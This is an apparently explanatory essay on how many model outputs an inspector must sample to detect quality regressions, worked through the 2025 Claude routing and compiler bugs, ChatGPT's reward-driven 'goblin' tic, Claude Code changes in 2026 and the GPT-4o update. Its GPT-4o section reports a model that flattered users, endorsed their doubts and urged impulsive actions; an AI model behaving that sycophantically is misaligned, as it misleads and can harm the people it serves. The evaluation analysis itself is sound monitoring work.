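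This reader can detect the routing error only as a change in the share of wrong-looking answers, because no single output can prove it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the reader would have to compare about 386,000 answers with as many from before 5 August. At the rate of the worst hour, 3.6% of answers would look wrong, and about 1,300 answers from each period would be enough.

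If each answer is labelled with the server that produced it, telling a 12% rate from a 2% rate takes only about 80 answers from each kind of server. Better still, a program could check the length of each request against the type of server that handled it, without anyone reading the answers. Each misrouted request would then be recognisable, and 373 randomly chosen records would be enough after all. This assumes that Anthropic keeps such records and that someone thinks to check them. The evidence was in records of how the system ran, as it was with the graders that could see the model's reasoning.

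### Thai characters in an English answer

Corrupted text is far easier to find. A program can search answers for Thai or Chinese characters and flag those where the user wrote in English and did not ask about either language. If one answer in 100,000 contained such characters, the program would need to search about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one. That is a small job for a computer, but a person would need about five years to read that many. The search would miss corruption that produced a wrong English word, and it would not measure the quality of the rest of an answer.

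Anthropic did not have a test like this in its release process until after the incident. Even so, the corruption on Opus 4.1, its most capable model, was brief. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, put it at 56.5 hours, based on Anthropic's first notice. According to that notice, users may have seen lower intelligence, malformed responses or trouble with tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) records that the notice appeared on 29 August at 17:02 UTC, about 39 hours after the problem on Opus 4.1 ended. By then the routing error had been present for 24 days, and Anthropic had not yet announced it.

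### Why Anthropic's tests did not reveal the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements. Engineers also did spot checks, and new versions went first to a small group of users. Anthropic later acknowledged that these tests did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In a programming test, for example, the model might write a line with a syntax error, run the code and correct the line. It would pass if the test scored only the finished program, even though a user watching the same session would have seen the mistake and waited for the repair.

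Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model normally fails 2% of the tasks in a 1,000-task test, and fails 12% when its requests are misrouted, as above. A normal run has 20 failures on average, and chance typically moves that number by four or five. Misrouting 0.8% of the requests would add less than one failure. Misrouting 16% would add 16, which should be noticeable, but only if the test requests went through the same routing as real users' requests, during the hours when the error was at its worst. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing error, however many tasks it contains. Anthropic did not say exactly how its tests reached the model, but it has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, which suggests this was a weakness.

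Releasing a change to a small group first limits the damage but also reduces the evidence. If that group sends 1% of all requests, it produces only about 1% of the complaints.

Anthropic's privacy and security rules limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. These limits kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Users choose which conversations to report, so the share of reported conversations that are faulty is a poor estimate of the failure rate among all requests. Automatic searches can partly avoid these problems by counting odd characters or misrouted requests without showing the conversations to anyone.

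### User reports as a sample

Users together see every answer, far more than any team of inspectors could read, and they usually know what they wanted. But most don't report bad answers, and those who do can't tell a server fault from an ordinary mistake.

Suppose users send a million requests a day and complain about one in every 100 answers that look wrong. With the error rates assumed above, the company normally receives 200 complaints a day. Misrouting 0.8% of requests adds eight, which is less than the typical daily variation of about 14. Misrouting 16% for a whole day would add 160, an increase that would be obvious in a daily count. The real events followed this pattern. Anthropic found the first reports in early August hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change.

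In principle, the company could have found the weaker signal by adding up complaints over several weeks. After 24 days there would be about 190 extra complaints on top of 4,800, and chance variation in that total is only about 70. This works if the normal number of complaints is known and steady, which it rarely is. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post, complained that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. It suggested that Anthropic might have lowered quality on purpose to manage load, and linked the problem to tighter usage limits that took effect on 28 August. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand. The complaint alone is not enough to tell whether one of the faults caused the problem or the model just handled the document badly.

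The routing error also affected users very unevenly. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, said that the error degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. A small percentage of requests can affect that many people because active users send many messages. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

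As a rough illustration, suppose every user sends 300 messages and 0.8% of all messages are misrouted, an average of 2.4 per user. If each message were misrouted independently, 91% of users would have at least one. If stickiness confined the misrouting to 30% of users, those users would average eight each. If one in ten misrouted answers looks wrong, someone with eight has a 57% chance of seeing at least one that does, and several bad answers in a row are more likely to prompt a complaint. The other 70% of users would honestly report that nothing had changed. An inspector, unlike a user, should read one answer from each of many conversations, for the same reason as with grouped training episodes.

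The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts that by late August developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Anthropic knew that reports were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to recent changes. It did not immediately link the rise on 29 August to the traffic change made that day. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Specific examples and descriptions of what had changed eventually helped engineers separate the causes.

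OpenAI had a similar experience a few weeks later with Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that began with public complaints, although the company's main product metrics showed no immediate sign of trouble. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware involved, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. The team found several small faults but no single large one that explained the complaints. One of the small faults, which users had already reported, was a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At a rate of 0.25%, an inspector would have needed to read 1,197 random sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it.

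### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic replaced the approximate method for finding likely tokens with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It continued to ask users for reports, which in 2026 led it to discover three more changes that had made Claude Code worse (Anthropic, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026).

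Some engineers thought the plan relied too much on testing the whole model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The criticism seems fair for the compiler bug. A unit test could run the approximate and exact methods on the same probabilities and report any case where the most likely token was missing, without anyone having to notice a slightly worse answer. But the test would have had to include the batch sizes and model configurations that triggered the bug.

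Customers can also monitor a model by sending it the same short prompts at regular intervals. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this every hour for 189 services over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method compares the token probabilities that a service reports, and costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method for services that return only text. It uses prompts for which even a tiny change in the model strongly alters the distribution of answers.

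If a single reply could identify the wrong server, a user sending one request an hour from 5 August would have had a 95% chance of detecting the routing error by about 20 August, after 373 requests. Detecting it by comparing whole distributions of replies is harder, because the 0.8% of replies that come from the wrong server are mixed with normal ones. Anthropic can avoid this problem by testing each type of server separately, which its customers cannot do.

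## The word goblin in ChatGPT's answers

Between November 2025 and April 2026, users and people at OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers about unrelated subjects. An answer that compares a confusing contract clause to a goblin can still be good, so only a comparison with a baseline can reveal that the models had started mentioning creatures more often. How many answers the comparison needs depends on how common the word was before, which answers the inspector samples, and whether the inspector knows which word to count.

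### From a few goblins to a faulty reward

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

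OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and the word "goblin" became hard to miss. In a forum thread that month, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 reported seeing it in over half of their conversations. One chat used the word three times in four messages, including in a warning about "legal goblins". OpenAI's staff had also noticed, and a second analysis gave them their first clue. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed it to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

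Those instructions explained only part of the habit. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex to compare outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If the reward favoured neither kind of output and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 3% of the time.

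The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but in samples taken during training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that some answers containing these words went back into training as examples to imitate, which made the model more likely to use them again. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin".

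OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. Employees who tried the new model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, five days after the model's release, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

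### Why one goblin is weak evidence

Some answers should mention goblins, such as those to users who are writing fantasy stories or asking about folklore, so even a model that doesn't overuse the word will sometimes produce it. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the share of answers with "goblin" has risen by 175%, from 1 in 1,000 to 2.75 in 1,000. The inspector opens one random answer and finds the word. That is 2.75 times as likely if the rise is real, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a rise goes up to 23%. This is weaker evidence of a failure than an answer that breaks off in mid-sentence, which would be enough to show a failure by itself.

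*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context needs. A high count alone therefore doesn't make an expression a tic, because a technical term may need repeating. Wu, Li and colleagues recommend using text with a similar purpose and audience as a baseline.

An earlier version of the same model is a natural baseline, but its users may have asked about different things. GPT-5.1 came out in mid-November. In late October, users would have asked its predecessor about Halloween costumes and decorations, so a comparison with those weeks could understate the rise in the use of "goblin". The inspector can avoid this by sending the same prompts to both versions.

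Longer answers can also increase the number of mentions. If a model writes 20% more words, it will mention goblins 20% more times even if its rate per word stays the same. Length alone could explain a rise of 175% only if the answers had become almost three times as long. But it could account for a good part of a smaller rise, like that of "gremlin", and OpenAI does not say whether it adjusted for length. Wu and colleagues suggest reporting length alongside the share of responses that contain a phrase, and distinguish that share from the number of mentions per thousand words.

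### The sample size for a comparison

An inspector who compares two versions can report a shift when the samples differ only by chance (a false positive) or miss a real shift (a false negative). Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that researchers limit the first risk by choosing a significance level, α, which is the highest chance of a false positive they will accept when nothing has changed. They usually set α at 5% and the chance of a false negative, β, at 20%. The power of the comparison, which is its chance of detecting a real shift of a stated size, is then 1 − β, or 80%.

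Let p1 be the share of answers that contain the word in the old version, and p2 the share in the new one. The inspector takes n independent answers from each version and subtracts one observed share from the other. A single answer has variance p(1 − p), as in the design effect, so each observed share has variance p(1 − p)/n. The two variances add, and the difference between the shares has a standard error of

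SE = √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n).

In large samples, the difference is approximately normally distributed. If nothing has changed, the distribution centres on zero, and 5% of it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An inspector who reports a shift only when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, will therefore raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In the formula below, 1.96 is z_α/2. The false alarm rate, α, is divided by 2 because the inspector watches for both rises and falls.

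If the word has become more common, the curve centres on p2 − p1 instead. Eighty per cent of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, and this 0.84 is z_β. For a power of 80%, that point has to fall exactly on the threshold for reporting a shift, so

p2 − p1 = (z_α/2 + z_β) × SE.

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of answers from each version:

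n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

At 5% significance and 80% power, the first factor is (1.960 + 0.842)², or about 7.85. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula. The derivation simplifies slightly by using the same standard error whether or not anything has changed. A version in *Statistical primer* uses two standard errors, which changes the goblin result below by three answers.

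Naqvi and colleagues warn against planning a study around a relative difference instead of an absolute one. OpenAI's text gives only relative rises for the two words, so the calculation needs an assumption about how common they were before. Suppose each appeared in 1 of every 1,000 answers before GPT-5.1, and never more than once in an answer. For "goblin", p1 is then 0.001 and p2 is 0.00275, and

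n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.002742) / 0.00175² ≈ 9,600.

For "gremlin", p2 is 0.00152 and n is about 73,000. At two minutes an answer, reading both samples for the goblin comparison would take one person 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. The gremlin comparison would take well over two years. The table shows how many answers are needed from each version for other starting rates.

| Share of answers with the word before GPT-5.1 | "Goblin", up 175% | "Gremlin", up 52% |
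|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 7,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,600 | 73,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96,000 | 731,000 |

If a word is ten times rarer, the inspector must read ten times as many answers, as with ordinary failures. The expected number of mentions is the same in every row: about 10 goblins from the old version and 26 from the new one, or about 73 gremlins and 111. A rise from 10 to 26 is unlikely to be chance. The rise in gremlins is proportionally smaller, so detecting it takes more mentions.

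The normal curve is a rough approximation here because one of the samples has only ten mentions. A standard correction raises the figure of 9,600 to about 10,700. An inspector interested only in rises could use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and lowers 9,600 to about 7,600. Kaur's 3,679 prompts and the 386,000 answers for the Claude routing error are figures for one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would need about 4,670 prompts and 490,000 answers.

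The usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 20% risk of a miss may be the wrong way round for this kind of inspection. Naqvi and colleagues trace them to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. For a company checking its own model, a false alarm may take a few hours to investigate, while a miss can let a habit into the next model's training data. Swapping the two risks would raise the goblin sample only from 9,600 to about 10,500, which seems well worth it.

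Much smaller samples are of little use. With 1,000 answers from each version and the same starting rate, the inspector expects one use of "goblin" from the old version and two or three from the new. About a quarter of the time, the new sample would contain no more uses than the old one.

The post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an outside test with even smaller samples. Its author asked five GPT versions what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, and collected ten replies from each. Goblins came up in one reply from GPT-5 and one from GPT-5.1, and in none from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The author took this and several one-word tests as evidence against reward training as the cause of the habit. But ten replies without a goblin are compatible with a rate of up to 26%, and a question about fantasy is a poor test for stray metaphors in answers about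 contracts. The post also quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, which plotted creature words across GPT versions in its own traffic and confirmed the rise. Arena had far more answers to count, and they came from whatever its users asked.

Once the word "goblin" appears in a chat, it may well appear again, as in pants2's example, so the design effect applies here too. With four answers from each conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, which raises the sample needed from 9,600 answers to about 24,000.

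### Reading only the Nerdy answers

Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate about 27 times the average. That was 78 times the rate in all other answers, which contained the remaining third of the mentions.

If the average for GPT-5.4 was 1 in 1,000, about one Nerdy answer in 37 contained a goblin, against one in 2,900 elsewhere. An inspector who reads random answers needs 2,995 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one goblin, but only 111 if all of them are Nerdy. The Nerdy answers also make a comparison possible within a single version. About 300 Nerdy answers and 300 others would be enough to show that the two groups differ, with no need for records of an earlier model. OpenAI reasoned in much the same way when it noted that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly across personalities.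 (All these figures still assume at most one goblin to an answer. If Nerdy answers often had several, the gain is smaller.)

PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports figures from a chart in OpenAI's post. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default, and fell in Efficient and Professional. These rises are much less even than those in OpenAI's training samples, so the habit may have spread less completely in ordinary use than the training result suggests.

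The number of answers an inspector must read depends heavily on the personality tested. Still assuming a rate of 1 in 1,000 overall, detecting the rise would take about 310 Nerdy answers from each version. If the default personality had the average goblin rate of all non-Nerdy answers, detecting its 64% rise would take about 243,000 answers from each version. An inspector might naturally test only the default, but would then have had little chance of noticing the change by reading.

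To read only Nerdy answers, the inspector must first suspect them. An inspector who suspects only that personality matters can read 111 answers from each of the eight personalities ChatGPT offered when GPT-5.1 came out. That takes 888 reads, well below 2,995. But answers can also be divided by language, subject, country or product, and most divisions would have split the goblin answers fairly evenly, without reducing the number to read.

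Singling out Nerdy earlier would not have helped as much either. If Nerdy's share of responses had stayed the same and every other personality had followed the default's 64% rise, Nerdy would have produced only about 8% of GPT-5.2's goblin mentions, and its rate would have been about three times the average instead of 27 times. A month or two later, there were no Nerdy answers to read. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. An inspector who had learned from the previous case to watch Nerdy would have needed to think of Codex instead.

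### Not knowing which word to count

The figure of 9,600 answers applies to an inspector who has already decided to count "goblin". An inspector who doesn't know which word to count could use a program to compare the frequency of every common word in the two versions' answers. If the program tests 10,000 words at 5% significance and nothing has changed, it will still report about 500 shifts by chance.

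The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 10,000 words then has to be significant at the 0.0005% level instead of the 5% level. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10,000 × 0.0005%, or 5%. This holds even if the words tend to appear together, as "goblin" and "gremlin" probably do.

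A stricter significance level raises z_α/2 from 1.96 to 4.56. The first factor in the formula becomes (4.56 + 0.84)², or about 29.2, which is 3.7 times as large as before. The table uses the starting rate of 1 in 1,000 and keeps the power at 80% for each word.

| Words tested | Increase in the sample | Answers per version for "goblin" | Answers per version for "gremlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9,600 | 73,000 |
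| 100 | 2.4 times | 22,800 | 174,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 times | 35,700 | 272,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 times | 48,400 | 369,000 |

Not knowing which of 10,000 words to look for increases the number of outputs that must be read less than fourfold, while a word that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many. Even a search through a million words and phrases needs only five times the original sample. This is because the tails of a normal curve thin out very fast, so a slightly higher threshold removes most of the false alarms.

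Wu and colleagues recommend a different precaution, finding candidate words in one sample and testing them in another. Otherwise a chance run of mentions can put a word on the list and then seem to confirm it. In November, OpenAI had something close to two separate samples. The words "goblin" and "gremlin" came from the researcher's own chats, and the count came from all of ChatGPT's traffic, where a few remembered chats would make no difference. The correction therefore had to cover only the tics on the staff's list, not every word in the dictionary.

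Researchers have run searches of this kind without choosing a word in advance. According to Wu and colleagues, Kobak and others searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had become more common than earlier years would predict. From the excess, Kobak's team estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The estimate applies to the whole collection and doesn't show who wrote any particular abstract. Similarly, a rise in the use of "goblin" across ChatGPT's answers doesn't show that any particular use of the word is a symptom.

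### Text search and human impressions

A program can count the word "goblin" in all 19,200 answers within seconds and pick out the roughly 36 that contain it, so comparing two goblin rates doesn't require reading every answer. An inspector can read those 36 in 72 minutes and separate unwanted metaphors from answers to questions about folklore. This check matters because some words are used legitimately much more often than others. When OpenAI looked for other creatures, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same pattern, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

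Search can also cover old answers and training data, as long as the company has kept them. It can detect changes far too small for any reader to notice. With ten million answers from each version, it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of only about 4% in a word that starts at 1 in 1,000 answers. At that scale the program would report many real changes, most of them harmless, since a new model is supposed to write somewhat differently from the old one. Gan points out that a very large sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant.

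A person then has to decide which changes matter, and a larger sample doesn't help with that. OpenAI knew in November that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but it did not trace the cause until after it released GPT-5.4 in March. Nothing suggests that a larger sample would have made it act sooner. An example of a conversation with the word in it, or a running count showing that the rise continued from version to version, might have.

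People found the word by reading answers. If 2.75 answers in 1,000 mention a goblin, someone who reads 50 answers a day sees about one a week, and may remember it because the word is odd in a reply about spreadsheets. People are much worse at noticing when a common word becomes more frequent. If the share of answers with "however" rose from 10% to 11%, detecting the change would take about 14,700 answers from each version, not many more than for "goblin", but a user would probably not complain about it. Another user in the thread that pants2 started recalled that ChatGPT had once overused "verdant", and thought this had been less noticeable.

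As with the complaints about Claude, though, impressions are a poor guide to the rate. "Over half of its conversations" can't be typical if the average is anywhere near 1 in 1,000. OpenAI used such reports to decide what to count, and measured the rates in its traffic. This approach seems right, but it depends on the habit being odd enough for somebody to mention.

Counting a particular word becomes less useful once a company acts against it. The instruction in Codex told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, so a low count there would show only that the model was following the instruction. It could still be making whimsical comparisons with imps or wizards. Wu and colleagues similarly note that banning words can change a text's wording without changing the judgement behind it. Removing the reward addresses something closer to the cause, but an inspector would still want to read some metaphors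 that don't mention creatures.

The investigation began in November with a complaint that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A text search can't count overfamiliarity directly because no single word marks it. People or another model have to rate each answer, and the inspector then compares average ratings, as with any small drop in quality.

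## Small drops in answer quality in Claude Code and GPT-4o

In spring 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude Code's answers had worsened. A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In both cases the company's usual tests had looked good before release. Anthropic's tests may have been too small or too narrow to show the drop, while OpenAI had no test for the quality that got worse.

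### Three changes to Claude Code

In a postmortem of 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes. One, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company accepted the loss in exchange for speed and misjudged how much users would mind. Users preferred the slower, better answers, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

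The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic meant Claude Code to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program also discarded it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the bug before release. A test could have revealed it only if a task paused for more than an hour. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

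On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a command) and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the length limits on 20 April.

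### The sample size for a 3% drop

Anthropic does not say whether 3% means three percentage points or three percent of the earlier score. InfoQ (2026) calls it a "3% quality drop", which doesn't settle the question. If the model used to complete 80% of the tasks, it would complete 77% on the first reading and 77.6% on the second. The two-sample formula from the goblin case gives the number of tasks needed to tell 80% from 77%, at 5% significance and 80% power:

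n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940 for each version.

Detecting a drop from 80% to 77.6% takes about 4,550 outputs per version, more than a drop to 77% would, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the drop. The starting rate of 80% is an assumption, since Anthropic published neither the scores nor the number of tasks. The "3%" drop seems more likely to mean three percentage points, as people often write a difference between two percentages that way.

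Few programming tests have 2,940 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, which is widely used, has 500. If each version attempted a separate set of 500 tasks, the comparison would have only a 21% chance of detecting a three-point drop.

### Running the same tasks on both versions

If the two versions attempt different tasks, one may happen to get a harder set, and the inspector can't tell whether a lower score comes from the tasks or the model. If both attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of each task cancels out when the inspector subtracts one score from the other.

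Score each task 1 for success and 0 for failure, and subtract the old version's score from the new one's. The difference is 0 if both versions got the same result, −1 if only the old one succeeded and 1 if only the new one did. Let c be the share of tasks on which the result changed, and δ the drop in the success rate. The squared difference is 1 for a changed result and 0 otherwise, so its average is c, and the variance is c − δ². For a small drop this is almost exactly c, which gives

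n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × c / δ².

If 10% of results change, the comparison requires 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 pairs. In a typical sample of that size, the new version fails 57 tasks that the old one completed and completes 30 that the old one failed. The other 783 tasks don't help show which version is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the changed results, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains.

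If the two versions succeeded and failed independently, about 34% of results would differ between them, and the required sample size would return to 2,940. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that both versions tend to fail the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects this overlap even between unrelated models and recommends pairing wherever practical.

The 10% figure may be too low. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At 80% success, about 16% of results change, which raises the requirement to about 1,400 pairs. Two versions that differ by only a few words in the prompt may still disagree this often, because even an unchanged version can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next.

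Averaging several runs of each task reduces this randomness. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that the randomness contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of tasks did. If the same ratio held for Claude Code, with 16% of results changing, one run of the 500 tasks on each version would have a 39% chance of detecting a three-point drop. Three runs on each version would raise that chance to just over 80%.

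More runs don't remove errors that affect only one version. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing resources available to the model shifted its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by six points. Success rates also seemed to vary with the time of day. An inspector should therefore run both versions on identical machines and alternate between them.

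The 3% drop may also have been partly chance. Anthropic reported a drop on one test from a broader set and did not say how many tests the set contained. If there were 20 and the length limits did no harm, at least one test would show a significant drop about 40% of the time. The chance of the same test showing a significant drop for both models is about 1%, so a real effect is much more likely. Its average size across all the tests was probably smaller than 3%, since Anthropic singled out the test where it appeared. Withdrawing the limits at once was still sensible, because the only downside was longer answers.

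The earlier tests may also have used the wrong tasks. Suppose the length limits cut the success rate from 80% to 65% on a fifth of tasks and had no effect on the rest, for an overall drop of three points. A test made up entirely of affected tasks would need only about 135 for each version to detect the 15-point drop, even without pairing, but a test with no affected tasks would miss it however many tasks it used.

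### Readers' ratings

For qualities such as clarity or tone, which have no pass or fail, a reader can rate each answer, say from 1 to 10. If individual ratings have standard deviation σ, the average of n ratings has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. The same steps as for rates then give

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²,

where δ is now the shift in the average rating. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.1², or about 1,570 outputs from each version. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this is a shift of 0.15 points. Someone who drew one answer at random from each version would find the old one better 53% of the time, so nobody is likely to notice such a shift in ordinary use.

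When the same reader rates both versions' answers to the same prompts, the sample size becomes

n = 2(1 − r)(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²,

where r is the correlation between the two ratings. A prompt that tends to get good answers from both versions raises r. So does a strict reader who marks both answers down, which is why one person should rate both. The table shows the sample sizes, with the total reading time in brackets at two minutes an output.

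| Shift, in standard deviations | Different prompts: outputs per version | Same prompts, r = 0.5: pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 (419 hours) | 3,140 (209 hours) |
| 0.1 | 1,570 (105 hours) | 785 (52 hours) |
| 0.2 | 393 (26 hours) | 197 (13 hours) |
| 0.5 | 63 (4 hours) | 32 (2 hours) |

Miller works a similar example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 and a shift of 0.03, and gets 969 questions. Under those assumptions the answer should be about 727, because the variance of the paired difference is 1/12, not the paper's 1/9.

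Another language model can do the rating, which makes samples of this size affordable. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used AI judges to look for changes in models' willingness to do harmful things. Most of the noise came from the models being tested, not the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. A judge's biases also tend to cancel if they are the same before and after the change. Kaplan first compared two samples from one unchanged model, which shows how large a difference chance alone produces. The same check would work with human readers.

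### The GPT-4o update

An average score can also improve while the model gets worse in a way that nobody is measuring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update whose rollout finished on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

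Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests, and experienced staff had talked with the model. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update. The company began to withdraw it three days after the release was complete, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

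A larger A/B test would probably not have changed that decision. The test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between two answers. OpenAI had just added a training reward based on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the model was likely to do well on the test. Testing with ten times as many users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the answers, but it would not have shown whether the answers were good.

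OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, though a simple one would have taken little work. An inspector can write prompts in which the user states something false or proposes a rash plan, and measure the share of answers that agree with the user. If that share rose from 10% to 20% between versions, about 200 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Reading all 400 would take 13 hours.

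### What a few readers' impressions can establish

The expert testers noticed that something was off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to a post on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, odd models are common during development, and it can be very hard to say what is off about one. If testers feel uneasy about every new model, their unease is not evidence about any particular one.

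How strongly a tester's bad impression of an update suggests a fault depends on how often testers have the same impression of updates without faults. Suppose each tester finds something off in 20% of sound updates and 60% of faulty ones, and three out of five testers say that the new model feels off. That result is 6.75 times as likely if the update is faulty, so an inspector who began with a 10% probability of a fault should now put it at 43%. This assumes that the testers formed their opinions separately. If they had discussed the model first, their agreement would be weaker evidence.

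A probability of 43% easily justifies 13 hours of reading, though it doesn't prove a fault. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a probability of a few percent would have justified spending that long on a measurement. Deciding what to measure is harder. The inspector could ask each tester for the conversations that felt wrong, look for a pattern in them, and then test for it with new prompts, which are needed for the same reason as with the candidate words in the goblin case.

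OpenAI has since promised to let such impressions block a launch, even when A/B results look good. That seems the right default for an update that can wait a week. A company that follows it should also record how often its testers raise doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, because it needs that record to estimate a figure like the 20% above.

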